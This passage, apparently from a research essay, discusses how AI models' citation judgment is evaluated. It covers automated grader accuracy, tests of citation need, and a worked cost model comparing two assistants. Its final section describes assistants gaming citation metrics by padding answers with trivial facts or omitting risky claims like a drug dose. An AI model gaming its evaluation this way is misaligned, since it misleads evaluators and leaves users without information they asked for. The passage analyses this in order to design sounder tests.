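Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems could label claims from memory with a special marker. Readers would learn more from this marker than from no marking at all, and evaluators could see which claims the model treated as safe to state without a source.

### How accurate automated graders are

People can't check tens of thousands of citations, so nearly all these scores depend on automated graders. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight graders on a long report covering 25 subjects. The researchers had planted errors in about 60% of the report's claims. For example, one claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook page that is relevant but describes the series as infinite.

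The report had 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. For each pair, graders judged whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, so each grader made 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed the correct labels. A person reviewed all the labels and settled the 378 cases where the models' labels differed.

The graders' F1 scores, calculated here for recognizing good citations, ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for relevance and from 0.65 to 0.75 for support. The differences in support scores could be due to chance. The most expensive grader cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price was a poor guide to quality.

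Two graders with similar F1 scores made opposite mistakes. Of the 624 citations, 115 supported their claims. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 of these and about 71 bad ones, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 61 good citations and 12 bad ones, for an F1 of 0.65. If used in training, GPT-5.4-mini would often reward bad citations, and GPT-OSS-120B would often fail to reward good ones. Most of the graders were too strict, and Leung and colleagues warn that training with a strict grader could teach a model to cite too little or hedge too much.

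These figures come from one document full of planted errors, so they may understate how well graders do on ordinary answers. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.71 for support here but 0.87 in *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues' (2025) test of research reports. Part of the gap may be because good citations are rare in the document with planted errors, which lowers F1 even if a grader's error rates stay the same.

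### Scores that ask whether a sentence needs a source

Recall, precision, accuracy and thoroughness don't measure whether a claim needed evidence. A correct link to a physics textbook for the freezing point of water scores the same as a correct link to a medicine's leaflet for its dose.

Some scores include a narrow test of whether a sentence needs a citation. When a sentence has no citation, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether it only introduces, connects, summarizes or reasons from other parts of the answer. The sentence gets full marks if it does and zero if it doesn't. They don't ask this about sentences that have a citation, so a needless citation doesn't lower the score. Hirsch and colleagues use the same question to decide which sentences to leave out of their scores. By this standard, a sentence stating the freezing point of water needs a source, because it adds a new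 fact to the answer.

Han and colleagues go further by sorting claims into six types. When an uncited claim relies on a source cited earlier in the report, their software finds and checks that source. Under their sorting instructions, which Hirsch and colleagues reuse, "widely accepted facts" need no citation, which is close to the courts' idea of general knowledge. But the software doesn't verify a specific claim that has no source anywhere in the report, such as a claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The sorting is also imperfect. In the setup that Han and colleagues chose, the grader separated claims to verify from the rest with an F1 of 0.79.

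None of these questions accounts for how likely the claim is to be wrong or how much harm an error would do. A painkiller dose and the weekday of 1 January 2000 are both specific facts, so a missing source counts the same for both.

The closest model for a better test is *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), in which specialists in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work and judged the answers of six systems. They recorded whether each claim was correct and whether it needed a citation. They judged that only 17% to 22% of claims needed no citation. Even systems that retrieved documents before writing gave no citation for 18% of the claims that needed one. The main results treat correctness and the need for a citation separately, but a researcher could use the same labels to check whether wrong claims were more likely to have evidence.

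### Labels for a better test

A test of judgment could start with a fixed set of realistic conversations, including what the user plans to do with the answer. The evaluator would run the assistant on them with and without search, so that errors it corrects by searching still count. Each claim needs three labels:

- Truth is whether the claim was correct on the day of the answer, according to people who checked it independently of the assistant's sources.
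- Citation need is whether readers like the user would want a source, according to several of them.
- Stakes are the loss L if the user relied on the claim and it was wrong.

The evaluator can use the truth labels to compare how often the assistant gives evidence for wrong claims and for right ones. The citation-need labels allow the same comparison between claims that readers want a source for and claims they would accept without one. The second comparison is necessary because some true claims need evidence too. For example, a surprising finding about rent control may be correct, but few readers should accept it on an assistant's word.

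Rates treat every claim alike, so the evaluator also needs a total cost. Using the quantities in the error-risk formula, it is

total cost = c × backed claims + L × wrong claims left bare + (1 − d) × L × wrong claims backed

If L varies between claims, the evaluator adds up the losses one claim at a time.

### Two assistants that back 20 claims each

Suppose assistants A and B each make 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and each back 20 claims with evidence. A backs 8 of its wrong claims and B backs 2. The penalty c for giving evidence is 1, and the chance d that evidence catches an error is 0.5. The table compares both assistants with backing every claim and backing none.

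| Strategy | Total cost if L = 20 | Total cost if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 + 2 × 20 + 8 × 10 = 140 | 20 + 2 × 100 + 8 × 50 = 620 |
| Assistant B | 20 + 8 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 200 | 20 + 8 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 920 |
| Back everything | 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 | 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 |
| Back nothing | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A backs 80% of its wrong claims and 13% of its right ones. B backs 20% of each, so its choices are no better than chance. At L = 20, a claim is worth backing if its risk of error is above 10%, which is also the average risk here. Backing a random claim therefore has no net benefit on average, and B does no better than an assistant that never cites anything. A has a net benefit of 60 because it uses the same number of citations as B but puts more of them on claims that are wrong.

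At L = 100, the threshold falls to 2%. Of the 80 claims that A leaves without evidence, 2 (2.5%) are wrong, so all 80 are now worth backing too. Backing them adds 80 to the total and removes 100 in losses, so backing everything beats A by 20. Good judgment about which claims to back is most valuable at moderate stakes. With these numbers, A has the lowest total of the four when L is between 5 and 80. Below that range, evidence isn't worth adding, and above it, the assistant should back everything unless it can pick out its errors even better than A does. This supports a stricter rule for medical answers than for trivia.

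One serious claim can change the result when most stakes are moderate. Suppose L is 20 for every claim except a painkiller dose, for which it is 100, and the dose is one of the two wrong claims that A made without evidence. A's total rises from 140 to 220. Backing every claim would now total 240, so A's lead shrinks from 60 to 20.

The standard citation scores would rank A below B. Suppose that every cited page is accurate and that the assistants add links without correcting their answers. The links then support the right claims but not the wrong ones. A has 12 good citations out of 20, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 12%. B has 18 out of 20, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 18%. An assistant that backed every claim would score 90% on both. Training on these scores would push A toward backing safer claims, and then toward backing every claim.

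### Measuring what the evidence does

In a real test, the evaluator would have to measure d. One way is to give some readers the answers with evidence and others the same answers without it, and ask both groups to mark the claims they think are wrong. If readers without evidence catch none of the errors and readers with evidence catch 20%, d is 0.2. At L = 20, A's total loss is then 188, compared with 200 for backing nothing and 260 for backing everything. Most of A's advantage disappears because readers make little use of the evidence.

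A third group should see the same number of citations attached to randomly chosen claims, to test whether the placement of citations matters. The evaluator should also count the correct claims that readers reject, because otherwise evidence that only made readers more suspicious would look helpful.

Searching can also make the answer itself better or worse. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add citations while answering questions about long documents. An evaluator should therefore compare the assistant's claims with and without search, and penalize it for any correct claim that becomes wrong with search.

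To check separately whether a claim came from the source, the evaluator can alter a value in the source and run the question again, as Abbas and colleagues did. If the claim doesn't change, it should get the lower d measured for readers alone. An assistant should pass if it tells the reader that the page conflicts with what it remembers. This check works for dates, names and doses, but not for a claim about the effects of rent control, which has no single value to alter.

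### Uncertain labels and different readers

Mistakes in the truth labels make a good assistant look worse. If the checkers wrongly mark 5% of the 90 right claims as false, they add about 4.5 claims to the 10 that are really wrong. A backs few of the added claims, so its measured backing rate for claims marked false falls from 80% to about 59%, while B's stays at 20%.

Accurate labels for whether claims are correct are hard to get. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, specialists called only slightly more than half the claims definitely correct, perhaps because they had little time to check. An automated checker had an F1 score of 0.92 for correct claims but only 0.12 for incorrect ones, though it used models from 2023.

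The backing rate is also imprecise when the sample contains few errors. With only 10 wrong claims, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%. If 10% of claims are wrong, an evaluator would need 1,000 claims to get 100 wrong ones.

Some claims shouldn't get a truth label. For a claim about rent control, labelers could instead check whether the answer says that economists disagree and cites good research on each side. DeepTRACE's measure of one-sided answers is a start, but an answer can pass it with a single weak sentence for the other side.

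Whether a claim is labeled as needing a citation depends on who labels it. A pharmacist may accept a routine dose without the source that a worried relative would want. Malaviya and colleagues had only one specialist judge each claim. An evaluator could collect labels from each group separately and score the assistant against the labels from the user's group. A score averaged across groups could look fine even if relatives got too few sources and pharmacists too many.

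### Assistants that cite to please the test

An assistant trained on any of these measures will exploit that measure's weaknesses. It could improve its backing rates by padding answers with obvious facts. If assistant A added 100 trivial but true claims without sources, the share of its right claims that it backs would fall from 13% to 6%, and it would seem more selective. The total penalty wouldn't change, because a right claim without a source adds no penalty. But the penalty per claim would fall by half, so evaluators should report the penalty per question.

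Leaving out risky claims is harder to prevent. An assistant that never mentions the dose can't get it wrong, so its total penalty goes down even if the user asked for the dose. The evaluator would have to list the claims each answer needs and penalize missing ones. The penalty for a missing dose should be smaller than for a wrong one, so that an assistant that can't find a reliable figure does better by saying so than by guessing.
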